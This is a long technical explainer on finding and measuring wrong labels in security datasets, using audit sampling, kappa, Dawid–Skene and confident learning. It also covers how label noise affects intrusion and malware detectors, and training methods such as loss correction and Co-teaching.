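Auditors can reduce the work by sampling suspicious flows at a higher rate than others. To keep the estimate unbiased, they must know each flow's chance of selection and weight each flow they check by one divided by that chance. For example, a checked flow that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five flows.

Auditors can use a detector's scores to find suspicious flows. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring flows labelled benign contain 150 of the 200 hidden attacks. The auditors check 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the remaining 988,201. They should find about 30 hidden attacks in the high-scoring group, each with a weight of 5, which gives an estimate of 150 for that group. A random sample of 4,000 from all the flows labelled benign would probably contain one hidden attack or none.

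The low-scoring group still makes the estimate unreliable. Its 50 hidden attacks are so sparse that about nine audits in ten would find none of them and estimate the total at around 150. The tenth would find one, count it as 494, and estimate the total at around 640. The estimate is unbiased because it averages to the correct 200 over many audits, but any single audit could be far off. The auditors should therefore report the low-scoring group separately. If they make 2,000 checks there and find no hidden attacks, the group could still hold almost 1,500.

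Disagreements between two labelling sources can also help find wrong labels. Suppose a second source misses 30% of attacks and labels 0.1% of benign flows as attacks, and its errors are independent of the first source's. Among the flows that the first source labelled benign, it would flag 140 of the hidden attacks and about 998 benign flows. Checking these 1,138 flows would find those 140 attacks, whereas 15,000 random checks would find about three.

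The auditors can then estimate how many attacks both sources missed. If the second source flags 70% of the attacks that the first labelled correctly, it should also flag about 70% of those the first missed. The 140 it found would then be about 70% of the hidden attacks, which gives a total of 140/0.7 = 200, about 60 of which both sources missed. This works only if the sources make independent mistakes. If both miss the same stealthy attacks, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the audit will reveal the error.

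### When annotators agree

Two annotators who label the same events will agree on some of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, used kappa to check an audit of software vulnerability labels. Many datasets label a function, a named block of code, as vulnerable because a security fix changed it. But a fix may also change harmless functions. One fix to the zstd compression library changed four functions, and the BigVul dataset labelled all four vulnerable, although three of the changes only added logging. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent try to trigger the supposed flaw in each function, then repeat the test on the repaired code. They compared the results for BigVul with the judgements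 of another team, Risse and colleagues, who had relabelled some of the same functions by hand. The reported counts give this table:

| | Human team: vulnerable | Human team: not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: label confirmed** | 31 | 17 | 48 |
| **Agent: label rejected** | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| **Total** | 35 | 57 | 92 |

The agent and the human team agreed on 71 of 92 functions, or 77.2%. Multiplying their two shares for each answer and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance, (48/92 × 35/92) + (44/92 × 57/92) = 49.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.772 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.495) = 0.55, which is conventionally considered moderate. Two human teams who had labelled 70 of the same functions also had a kappa of 0.55, so the agent did about as well by this measure as another group of experts.

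Kappa depends on how common each class is, as well as on how accurate the annotators are. Suppose two annotators label the million flows independently, each with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.001. They agree on 99.77% of flows, but chance agreement is 99.64%, so kappa is only 0.36. If half of the flows were attacks, the same two annotators, with the same error rates, would agree on 84% of flows and kappa would be 0.66. A low kappa on rare attacks therefore doesn't prove that the annotators are careless, and kappas from datasets with different base rates are hard to compare.

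When attacks are rare, it also helps to report how often the annotators agree on attacks. In this example, at least one annotator labels 2,957 flows as attacks, and both label 641 of those (22%) as attacks. Neither kappa nor this percentage measures accuracy, because two annotators who follow the same mistaken rule can have a kappa of 1.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Sometimes nobody can supply better labels for comparison, but several sources have labelled the same events. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each source's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. For two classes, it works like this:

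1. Guess each flow's true class, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate the base rate and each source's *a* and *b*.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each flow is an attack. A reliable source now counts for more than an unreliable one.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting a flow with a 90% probability as nine-tenths of an attack and one-tenth of a benign flow.
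5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Take three sources, each with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.001, and a base rate of 0.1%. If two of them flag a flow and one doesn't, the two explanations have these probabilities:

- Attack: 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.000128
- Benign: 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000001

The flow is an attack with a probability of about 99%. If only one source flags it, the same calculation gives 3%.

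Multiplying the rates assumes that, among flows of the same true class, the sources make mistakes independently. That assumption often fails in security. Suppose the two sources that flagged the flow use the same rule set, so they always agree. Their two flags are then one piece of evidence, and the correct probability is about 14% instead of 99%. Attacks that every source finds hard to detect cause a similar problem, because the method treats the absence of any flags as strong evidence that a flow is benign.

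This may not be visible in the data. With two sources there are five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each source), but the four possible combinations of labels supply only three independent proportions. With three sources there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions, so the model can usually fit the data exactly, which leaves no way to test whether the sources are independent. A fourth source allows this test. A small hand-checked sample is also valuable, especially if it includes flows that no source flagged.

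### Confident learning

A dataset often has only one label per event. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) checks that label against a trained model's predictions.

The procedure splits the data into parts, four in the paper's experiments. For each part, a model trained on the other three estimates the probability of each class for each event in that part, so every event's probabilities come from a model that was not trained on it. The attack threshold is the average probability of "attack" among events labelled attack, and the benign threshold is the average probability of "benign" among events labelled benign. Whatever its label, an event counts as an attack if its attack probability reaches the attack threshold, and as benign if its benign probability reaches the benign threshold. If it reaches both, it counts as the class with the higher probability, and if it reaches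 neither, the procedure leaves it out of the count.

In an invented set of 1,000 flows, 100 are labelled attack and 900 benign. The attack threshold is 0.64 and the benign threshold is 0.96.

| | Counted as attack | Counted as benign | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled attack** | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| **Labelled benign** | 9 | 801 | 90 | 900 |

The 20 and the 9 are suspected errors. The total number of errors can be estimated by scaling each row's counted flows up to the row total. The first row becomes 75 and 25, and the second becomes 10 and 890. That gives an estimated 35 wrong labels and 85 real attacks, so *a* is 10/85, or 12%, and *b* is 25/915, or 2.7%. Users can then delete the suspected errors or, more cautiously, have someone check them.

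Northcutt and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the errors exactly if three conditions hold. The noise must be class-conditional. A correct label must be more likely than a wrong one, in a sense that for two classes means *a* + *b* < 1. Errors in the model's probabilities must be too small to push events across the thresholds. Separate thresholds help with class imbalance because a class to which the model assigns low probabilities also gets a lower threshold.

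They don't help with a rare kind of attack inside a larger attack class. The cleaned CIC-IDS2017 data contain only 104 web-attack flows. A model trained on so few might give a held-out web attack a 2% probability of being an attack. Its 98% benign probability would pass the benign threshold in the example above, and the procedure would report a correct label as an error. An engineer who deleted every suspected error would delete the attacks most needed for training. The procedure can also flag correctly labeled hard cases, since it can't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong prediction.

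Labels may also be flagged as wrong because categories overlap. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a large image collection, had the label "projectile". Since a missile is a projectile, many people would call those labels imprecise but correct.

Results outside the original experiments vary a lot. For an image dataset for small devices, *Wake Vision* (2024) reports that people confirmed only 12% to 16% of the flagged labels as errors. For a text dataset, *CLEANANERCorp* (2024) reports 1,945 flagged issues, whereas the complete correction, including relabelling by hand, changed or added 9,605 labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the flagged errors and those that people recognised.

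How well confident learning finds wrong labels depends on the amount and type of noise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares it with another automated audit on the same images. Confident learning did slightly better on the milder human errors, about the same when 20% of labels were randomly wrong, and worse when 60% were. Systematic errors are harder to detect. On RVL-CDIP, confident learning estimated an error rate between 2% and 6% on documents where human reviewers found 11.8%. Larson and Leach explain that a model trained on consistently wrong labels learns to predict those labels with high confidence. Confident learning is therefore best used to choose which labels people should check first, and its estimated error rate needs to be checked against a random sample reviewed by people.

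### Auditing the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assigns each publicly reported software flaw one or more labels from the CWE catalogue of weakness types. These labels should name the cause of the flaw, and researchers use them to train and test security tools. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) audited 15,556 records from 2017 to 2026, all for open-source software with a public fix.

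Nong and colleagues built an AI tool with two parts. A classifier reads the description, advisory, code and fix, then picks the best match from 842 weakness types. It doesn't see the NVD label, and they didn't train it on NVD labels because it might have learned the errors they wanted to find. When its choice differs from the NVD's, a second model from a different developer judges whether the NVD label is still defensible. In separate tests of 100 cases each, the classifier chose the correct label 85% of the time and the judge was right 90% of the time. The classifier's test was probably fairly easy, because it included only records whose NVD label two of the researchers considered clearly right. Joyce and colleagues raise a similar concern about malware on which most antivirus engines agree.

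| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVD label and tool's choice identical | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| Labels overlap, both defensible | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| NVD label different but defensible | 990 | 6.36% |
| NVD label contradicted by the evidence | 564 | 3.63% |
| NVD label right, tool wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Most mismatches were defensible labels or the tool's mistakes, so counting every mismatch as an NVD error would have overstated the error rate, putting it at 50%.

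Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 564 flagged records, giving most weight to the fix. They confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of all records, and cleared the other 130. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87. In one error, the label named a flaw that writes past the end of a memory buffer, but a diagnostic tool and the fix both showed that the flaw was a read. The errors included 384 different combinations of wrong and correct labels, so a short list of automatic corrections would fix few of them.

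Human reviewers confirmed 77% of the judge's flags in the full audit, down from 98% in testing. Most of the drop occurred because real errors made up only about 6% of the mismatches in the audit, compared with half of the test cases. The judge's false alarm rate was about the same. It wrongly flagged one of the 50 test cases that were not real errors (2%) and 130 of the roughly 7,400 audit mismatches where the NVD label was acceptable (about 1.8%).

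The 2.8% is best read as a minimum, because the paper reports no comparable human review of the 14,992 records that the tool didn't flag. In testing, the judge missed 8 of 50 known errors. The classifier can also make the same mistake as the NVD, and the record then counts as an exact match and never reaches the judge. A random check of 300 unflagged records would help a good deal in estimating how many errors were missed. If it found none, the rule of thumb above would put the upper limit at about 150.

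### Labels that experts can't decide

Careful auditors sometimes lack the evidence to say whether a label is right. Zhang and Chen applied their method, which uses an agent to run tests, to all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels and rejected 19.0%. In 22.3% of cases the agent ran tests but the evidence was inconclusive, and in the remaining 1.5% it got no usable result. Failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that the code is safe, since the tests may not have used the right input. Zhang and Chen therefore rejected a label only when the test had run the disputed code under the right conditions and the source code showed why no flaw appeared.

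Two of the researchers reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions, reading the evidence it had gathered without knowing what it had decided. They supported 545, contradicted 12 and found the evidence insufficient for 24. This makes the decided cases fairly trustworthy, but the undecided labels could still be right or wrong. The error rate would be 19% if all of them were right and 43% if all were wrong. Leaving them out gives 25%, but that assumes they resemble the decided cases, and they are probably harder.

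More evidence wouldn't resolve every dispute, because the human team and Zhang and Chen were partly using different definitions of a correct label. In 17 of the 21 BigVul disagreements, the agent had confirmed a label that the human team rejected. In seven of these, the human team attributed the reported flaw to a different function in the same fix, and in the other ten it judged that the change wasn't a security fix. Zhang and Chen accepted any real defect in the labelled function, even if it wasn't the reported one.

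When attacks are rare, a few undecided cases can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the auditors in the worked example check 15,000 flows labelled benign and find three hidden attacks, but can't decide on 15 others (0.1%) because the company has deleted the packets. If all 15 are benign, *a* is about 20%, but if all 15 are attacks, the dataset contains about 1,200 hidden attacks and *a* is about 60%.

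## How wrong labels change what a detector learns

An audit estimates the missed-attack rate *a* and the false-label rate *b*. If label errors depend only on an event's true class, these two rates are enough to predict what a detector will learn from a very large training set. The prediction is fairly reassuring, because the errors change the detector's scores but not how it ranks events. However, real traffic often violates the assumptions, and some intrusion detectors have done much worse in experiments than predicted.

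### The score a detector learns

For example, 1,000 flows might have identical features and include 500 attacks. If 40% of attacks are mislabeled as benign (*a* = 0.4) and no benign flows are mislabeled as attacks (*b* = 0), only 300 of the 1,000 flows are labeled as attacks. A detector trained on these labels learns to estimate that 30% of such flows are attacks, when the true share is 50%.

In general, let *p* be the true probability that a flow with certain features is an attack. The share of these flows with an attack label is

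(1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

The first term counts attacks that keep their label, and the second counts benign flows falsely labeled as attacks. As its training set grows, a model trained to estimate probabilities approaches the sum of these terms. If *a* + *b* is less than 1, a higher *p* always means a higher learned score, so the ranking of events stays the same.

The threshold does move. A learned score above 0.5 now means that

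*p* > (0.5 − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

| *a* | *b* | Learned score | A cut at 0.5 fires when *p* is above | Cut that fires when *p* is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 + 0.799*p* | 62% | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6*p* | 83% | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4*p* | never | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6*p* | 50% | 0.50 |

The first row uses the rates from the worked example. In the third row, even an input that is certain to be an attack scores only 0.4, so a detector with a cut at 0.5 never raises an alarm. Lowering the cut to 0.2 fixes this completely. In the last row, the two rates are equal, so the cut at 0.5 stays correct.

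Angluin and Laird introduced the equal-rates model in 1988. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived the threshold for unequal rates and the corrected cut, (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues showed in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that the scoring function with the best AUC on the noisy labels also has the best AUC on the true classes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign event, so it depends only on how the scores rank the events.

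This can be enough for a security team. If the analysts can read 500 alarms a day, they take the 500 highest-scoring flows, and class-conditional noise doesn't change which flows those are. But the noise matters to anyone who reads the scores as probabilities. With the rates in the worked example, a flow with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack gets a score of about 0.0011, eleven times the true probability.

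### Noise raises the amount of data needed

The formula describes what a detector learns from unlimited data. With a real training set, the detector has to estimate the scores from a limited number of labels, and noise brings the scores closer together.

Suppose 0.2% of one kind of flow and 0.1% of another are attacks, and a detector has to learn the difference. With correct labels, it needs about 12,000 flows of each kind before the gap between their measured attack rates is twice its standard error. With the labels in the worked example, it needs about 27,500, because attacks labeled as benign shrink the gap by a fifth and false attack labels add random variation to both groups.

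Natarajan and colleagues study a training method that corrects for known noise rates *a* and *b*, and prove an upper bound on the extra error from training on a finite sample. The main term of the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*). For many kinds of model, it is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so keeping it as small as it would be with clean labels takes 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)² times as much data.

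That factor can be very large. In *Low-Quality Training Data Only?*, Qing, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained detectors of encrypted malicious traffic on 1,000 flows, half of them malicious, with 45% of the labels wrong. If both classes had that error rate, 1 − *a* − *b* would be 0.1 and the factor would be 100. Their system, RAPIER, had F1 scores of 0.77, 0.78 and 0.86 on three datasets. They report these as average improvements of 215% to 353% over existing methods. RAPIER relies partly on normal traffic clustering more tightly than malicious traffic, so it doesn't depend on the labels alone.

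### When errors depend on the event

The rule set with a gap, described earlier, is an example. Suppose the 200 missed attacks all come from one hacking tool that no rule covers. The tool's flows may still be easy to recognise from their features, so that 95% of flows with those features are attacks. Across all attacks *a* is still 0.2, but it is 1 for this tool and 0 for all other attacks. Putting *a* = 1 into the formula gives the tool's flows a score of *b*(1 − *p*), or 0.00005, compared with about 0.001 for an ordinary harmless flow.

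The detector therefore ranks this tool's attacks below harmless traffic. A threshold low enough to catch them would flag almost everything, and collecting more data labeled the same way would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula still holds when *a* and *b* vary from event to event. They assumed that *a* + *b* stays below 1 for every event, which rules out the hacking tool. The order of events can still change, but they found that it stays the same if errors are most common where the true class is most uncertain and become rarer as events get clearer, with a further condition on the difference between the two rates. This pattern is a reasonable model of the errors a person makes when sorting handwritten digits, but it fits a missing detection rule badly, because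 the rule's absence can hide attacks that would otherwise be obvious.

If attack and benign flows with the same features are equally likely to be mislabeled, a detector trained on those labels can still use a threshold of 0.5, but any other threshold must be adjusted for the label error rate. To flag flows with at least a 10% chance of being attacks, the detector needs a threshold of 0.108 for flows with a 1% error rate and 0.34 for flows with a 30% error rate. Detectors of rare attacks often need such low thresholds, and their builders rarely know the error rate for each kind of flow.

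Results can be poor in practice even in the favourable case. Menon and colleagues flipped labels on images of the digits 0 and 9, mostly near the boundary between them. The accuracy of a simple linear model fell from 98.5% with about 12% of the labels wrong to 74% with about 38% wrong.

More recent theory puts a limit on what any training method can achieve. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare how strongly the noisy labels and the true classes favour the correct answer for each event. For two classes this "relative signal strength" is

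(learned score − 0.5)/(*p* − 0.5),

or zero if the noise has moved the score to the wrong side of 0.5. If the signal is weak or absent for a share ε of events, then in the worst case any method trained only on the noisy labels has an extra error rate of at least about ε/2. A second term covers the remaining events. It grows as their signal weakens and shrinks with more data. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, with a minimum error proportional to the noise level.

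Both papers also find that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, comes close to the best possible guarantee. This is less reassuring when attacks are rare, because the guarantee applies to the overall error rate. If the detector can't learn to recognise the 200 hidden attacks in the worked example, it misses a fifth of all attacks, even though ε is only 0.0002.

### Memorising the wrong labels

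The detector described so far learns averages over many similar flows, but a large neural network has enough parameters to fit each label individually, including the wrong ones.

A network trains in repeated passes over the data, called epochs. In the early epochs, patterns shared by many flows usually influence the network most, so its prediction for a mislabelled flow tends to contradict the label. Once the network fits these patterns, most of the remaining mismatch between predictions and labels comes from wrong labels and unusual events. Further training reduces the mismatch by fitting those too, which researchers call memorisation.

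A network that fully memorised the labels in the worked example would give scores near 1 to the 999 benign flows labelled as attacks and scores near 0 to the 200 attacks labelled benign. It would then rank flows by their recorded labels, and the formula's guarantee would no longer apply.

Some methods look for wrong labels while the network's predictions still contradict them, because mislabelled examples then have a higher loss (a measure of the mismatch between score and label). Qing and colleagues warn that this difference in loss may disappear when the training set is small. Like confident learning, these methods can also mistake a correctly labelled rare attack for an error.

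How much memorisation harms the detector seems to depend on what the mislabelled examples look like. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy fell when the added images were copies from CIFAR-10 itself. It fell about half as much when they came from a related collection with other classes, and hardly at all when they were pure static. Apparently a network can fit a wrong label on static without changing how it classifies real images, but fitting a wrong label on a picture of a cat also changes its predictions for other cats.

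### Intrusion detectors trained on noisy labels

Wrong labels may be a particular problem for detectors trained on network traffic. In *CoLD* (2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues measured how several detectors degrade as the labels get worse. Their main dataset, MALTLS-22, contains benign traffic and 22 types of malicious traffic, all encrypted. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, changed labels only in the training part, and repeated each experiment three times. They measured performance by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

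The experiments used two kinds of artificial noise. "Asymmetric" noise gave a fixed share of attacks a benign label and left the labels of benign flows unchanged, so *a* equals the noise level and *b* is zero. "Symmetric" noise also gave the same share of benign flows attack labels, spread across the attack types. This differs from the usual meaning of "symmetric" because, in the paper's example, every mislabelled attack still becomes benign.

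ACID and CLEID are two recent intrusion detectors that were not designed specifically for wrong labels. Their macro F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Noise level | ACID, symmetric | CLEID, symmetric | ACID, asymmetric | CLEID, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.43 | 91.42 | 92.43 | 91.42 |
| 10% | 81.51 | 80.98 | 80.01 | 85.39 |
| 20% | 77.46 | 60.61 | 79.63 | 60.71 |
| 40% | 61.71 | 6.93 | 69.48 | 4.93 |
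| 50% | 31.74 | 2.73 | 39.30 | 3.42 |
| 60% | 4.38 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.35 |

The threshold formula can explain the bottom row. When 60% of attacks are labelled benign, "benign" is the most common label for every type of attack, so a model that predicts the most likely label will always predict "benign". About 37% of the flows in MALTLS-22 are benign, so predicting "benign" for every flow would give a macro F1 of about 2.35%, the same as CLEID's score under asymmetric noise.

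It can't explain the fall at 20%. At that level most attacks of each type still have the correct label, and the cut moves only from 50% to about 63%. Both detectors did well on clean labels, so few flows should lie between those values. Co-Teaching+, a method built for noisy labels, fell only from 91.12% to 89.18% under 20% symmetric noise. The labels evidently still held enough information to separate the classes, so much of the damage to ACID and CLEID must come from how they learn. Yang and colleagues suggest that one cause for CLEID may be that it creates extra training examples by mixing existing ones, which could spread wrong labels.

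Their broader explanation, which they call "local consistency", is that different classes of traffic have similar distributions on many individual features. For example, two malware families, Tiggre and Caphaw, have almost identical distributions of flow duration and total bytes. A detector can still separate the families by using other features. But when some flows have the wrong label, the detector can learn to associate that label with features the classes share, and the error then affects many correctly labelled flows. The CoLD system tries to prevent this by learning from several subsets of the features and discarding flows whose labels look inconsistent.

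They measured the overlap by comparing the classes one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for differences between two distributions. For some of the 20 least useful features, the test found no significant difference in more than 80 combinations of classes, and the classes overlapped considerably even on the 20 most useful features. The test can miss real differences when a class has few flows, so these counts may overstate the similarity.

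The explanation is plausible, and the experiment with static and real images supports it, since mislabelled examples did more harm when they resembled the real ones. At 20% symmetric noise, ACID also lost 15 points on MALTLS-22 and only about two on CIC-IDS2017, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, including the number of classes. A stronger test would vary only the overlap between classes.

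### How far the results apply

Leaving the test labels unchanged was a strength because the scores measure agreement with the best labels available. An engineer with only noisy labels would not have such a test set.

The training noise is less realistic because it was class-conditional, so stealthy attacks were no more likely to be mislabelled than obvious ones. The experiment therefore could not reproduce the case of the hacking tool, where the labelling source misses every attack of one kind. Yang and colleagues also tested two detectors on enterprise network logs, but again set the noise levels themselves. They report no noise-free scores for those logs, so the total drop in performance is unknown.

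Symmetric noise of 20% would also affect ordinary traffic very differently. In the worked example, it would put attack labels on 199,800 benign flows and leave them on 800 real attacks, so 99.6% of the attack labels would be false. The damage from a given noise level therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which was high in these experiments.

Yang and colleagues deliberately raised the base rate of attacks in CIC-IDS2017. They started from a corrected version, reduced the largest classes and dropped any class with fewer than 1,000 flows. This cut benign traffic from more than 80% of the data to 32.5% and left nine classes. They explain that a model could otherwise look accurate by labelling every flow benign. That is a fair concern about accuracy, but macro F1 already penalises such a model, and the 1,000-flow minimum removed the rarest attacks. Judging by the counts in Engelen and colleagues'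 correction, these would include the web attacks and the botnet.

The paper nevertheless describes the result as highly imbalanced, because it interprets its measure backwards. It defines a "Gini coefficient" as one minus the sum of the squared class shares and states that values closer to 1 mean greater imbalance. But the measure is 0 when every flow belongs to one class and highest when all classes are the same size.

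| Dataset | One minus the sum of squared shares |
|---|---|
| Worked example (0.1% attacks) | 0.002 |
| CIC-IDS2017 with more than 80% benign traffic | below 0.36 |
| CIC-IDS2017 as tested | 0.82 |
| Nine classes of equal size | 0.89 |
| MALTLS-22 as tested | 0.84 |
| 23 classes of equal size | 0.96 |

Both test sets were therefore roughly balanced by this measure. The results are good evidence that wrong labels can badly damage some intrusion detectors, but they provide little evidence about detectors of rare attacks.

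Macro F1 also doesn't show which mistakes the detectors made. Confusing two malware families lowers the score, but an analyst would still get an alarm, so the fall from 92% to 77% doesn't necessarily mean that the share of attacks detected fell by 15 points.

### Why image classifiers tolerated far more noise

The results look especially bad compared with the 2017 experiments on images. Rolnick and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. It still recognised about 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each correct one, another network was over 85% accurate.

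Part of the difference comes from how the wrong labels were distributed among the classes. A random choice among ten digits is correct a tenth of the time, so if images of a given digit had 100 random labels for every correct one, about 11 of those 101 labels were right and each of the nine wrong digits had about 10. The correct label was still slightly more common than any other. Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the errors on particular digits, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. In the intrusion experiments, every mislabelled attack was labelled "benign", so at a noise level of 50% the wrong label was as frequent as the correct one.

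The image experiments also kept all the correctly labelled examples and added noisy ones, whereas a labelling source that misses an attack replaces a correct label with a wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding wrong labels. They also trained separate networks with four learning rates at each noise level and reported the best result. Noisier data generally needed a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the network smaller.

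With enough data, random errors largely cancel out in training, and the small excess of correct labels determines what the network learns. Noisier labels require more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images (200 per digit) when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 (1,000 per digit) when there were fifty. By comparison, the cleaned CIC-IDS2017 data contain only 104 web-attack flows.

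## Training a detector when some labels are wrong

An engineer who can't collect more data to dilute the label errors can change the training procedure or clean the labels first. The options differ mainly in what they require. Correcting the loss requires good estimates of *a* and *b*. Selecting trustworthy examples needs a detector that is already roughly right. Using traffic patterns to clean the labels works only if attacks and benign flows look different.

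### Correcting the loss

Suppose a detector gives a flow the score *s*. A common choice of loss is −ln *s* if the label is "attack" and −ln(1 − *s*) if it is "benign". Call these L(attack) and L(benign). Natarajan and colleagues replace them with a corrected loss. For an event labelled attack it is

[(1 − *b*) L(attack) − *a* L(benign)] / (1 − *a* − *b*),

and for an event labelled benign it is

[(1 − *a*) L(benign) − *b* L(attack)] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

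In the worked example, a fifth of the attacks are mislabelled as benign, which lowers the scores the detector learns to give attacks. The correction makes the correctly labelled attacks raise those scores more, by just enough to compensate.

To see why it is enough, take a real attack. It has an attack label with probability 1 − *a* and a benign label with probability *a*, so its expected corrected loss is

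{(1 − *a*)[(1 − *b*) L(attack) − *a* L(benign)] + *a*[(1 − *a*) L(benign) − *b* L(attack)]} / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The L(benign) terms cancel. The L(attack) terms add up to (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*, which equals 1 − *a* − *b*, so the expression reduces to L(attack), the loss with a correct label. The same steps reduce a benign event's expected loss to L(benign).

For example, if a real attack has a score of 0.9, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.001, then L(attack) is 0.105 and L(benign) is 2.303. The corrected loss is −0.445 if the label is "attack" and 2.305 if it is "benign". The average is 0.8 × (−0.445) + 0.2 × 2.305 = 0.105, which equals L(attack).

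The individual values are far from that average. The gap between them is [L(benign) − L(attack)]/(1 − *a* − *b*), which is 2.75 here, compared with 2.20 for the uncorrected loss. That increase is modest, but the gap would be 22 if *a* and *b* were both 0.45. With a gap that large, a detector trained on a small dataset would mostly be fitting random labeling errors.

The negative value is also a sign of a risk of overfitting. As the score of a flow labelled attack approaches 1, L(benign) grows without limit, so the corrected loss has no lower bound. A network large enough to memorise single flows can therefore keep lowering its loss by pushing the scores of all 1,799 flows labelled attack towards 1, including the 999 that are benign.

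### When the error rates are wrong

An engineer has to plug in estimates, say *a*′ and *b*′. With unlimited data, training then leads to a score of

(share of similar flows labelled attack − *b*′) / (1 − *a*′ − *b*′).

The audit described earlier put *a* between 5% and 42%. Using 5% would make the corrected scores in the worked example about 16% too low, and using 42% would make them about 38% too high. These errors are tolerable for ranking because they mostly rescale the scores, although using 42% would give every flow with a true probability above about 72% a score of 1.

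When attacks are rare, overestimating *b* does more harm than underestimating it, which only leaves the correction incomplete. If the true value is 0.001 and the engineer uses 0.002, the formula gives a negative number for every flow with less than about a 1 in 800 chance of being an attack. Training pushes those scores to zero, so the detector can no longer rank a slightly suspicious flow above a harmless one.

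The same rates must also apply to every event in a class. They don't apply to the hacking tool that no detection rule covers, and correcting with the average *a* of 0.2 sends that tool's scores to zero as well.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to many classes with a transition matrix, a table of the probability that each true class receives each label. One version uses the inverse of the matrix to correct the losses, as above. Another, the "forward" version, converts the detector's prediction about the true class into a prediction about the label and compares that with the recorded label. With the rates in the worked example, a score of 0.9 becomes a 72% chance of an attack label. The forward version never produces a negative loss, so it is probably safer for neural networks. But a matrix for the 23 classes of MALTLS-22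 contains 506 separate error rates, and as Qing and colleagues point out, engineers usually don't know them.

Analysts who need only a ranking can skip the correction for label noise, because class-conditional noise doesn't change the ranking. Those who need probabilities can often train on the noisy labels, then subtract *b* from each score and divide the result by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is the fraction of positives labelled negative and *b* is the fraction of negatives labelled positive.

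### Keeping the examples with low loss

If the rates are unknown, the engineer can try to find the wrong labels early in training, while mislabelled examples still tend to have a high loss. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) built *Co-teaching* on this:

1. Start two networks with different random settings.
2. Have each network compute its loss on every event in a small batch.
3. Have each network select the events with the lowest loss. At first it selects all of them, and over the next several epochs the share falls to one minus the estimated noise rate.
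4. Train each network on the events that the other one selected.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

A single network that chose its own training examples would keep those whose labels it had already learned, including wrong ones. Two networks initialized differently make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. A later variant, Co-teaching+, concentrates on examples where the two networks disagree.

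The rule's weakness is that correctly labelled rare attacks also have a high loss. In the worked example, the noise rate is 0.12%, so if the rule is applied to all the flows at once, each network drops the 1,199 with the highest loss. Early in training, a network has trained on almost nothing but benign traffic and gives nearly every flow a low attack score, so the 1,799 flows labelled attack have the highest losses. If the network can't yet distinguish the real attacks from the false ones, it drops about two-thirds of each. That leaves about 267 real attacks and 333 false ones, the same mixture as before with a third as many examples. All 200 attacks wrongly labelled benign stay in the training set.

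Something similar seems to happen with malware. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution* (2023), tested eight methods for noisy labels on 6,674 Windows files from 11 malware families and a benign class. At least three experienced analysts had examined each malicious file. To make realistic errors, Wu and colleagues replaced a file's label with an antivirus vendor's label if any vendor disagreed with the original. This made about 14% of the training labels wrong, though the share varied by family, from 0.2% for WannaCry to 75% for Gamarue.

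The smallest family, Locky, had 57 training files, of which about 26 kept the right label. A network trained in the ordinary way recognised 44% of the Locky files in the test set, while one trained with Co-teaching+ recognised 2%.

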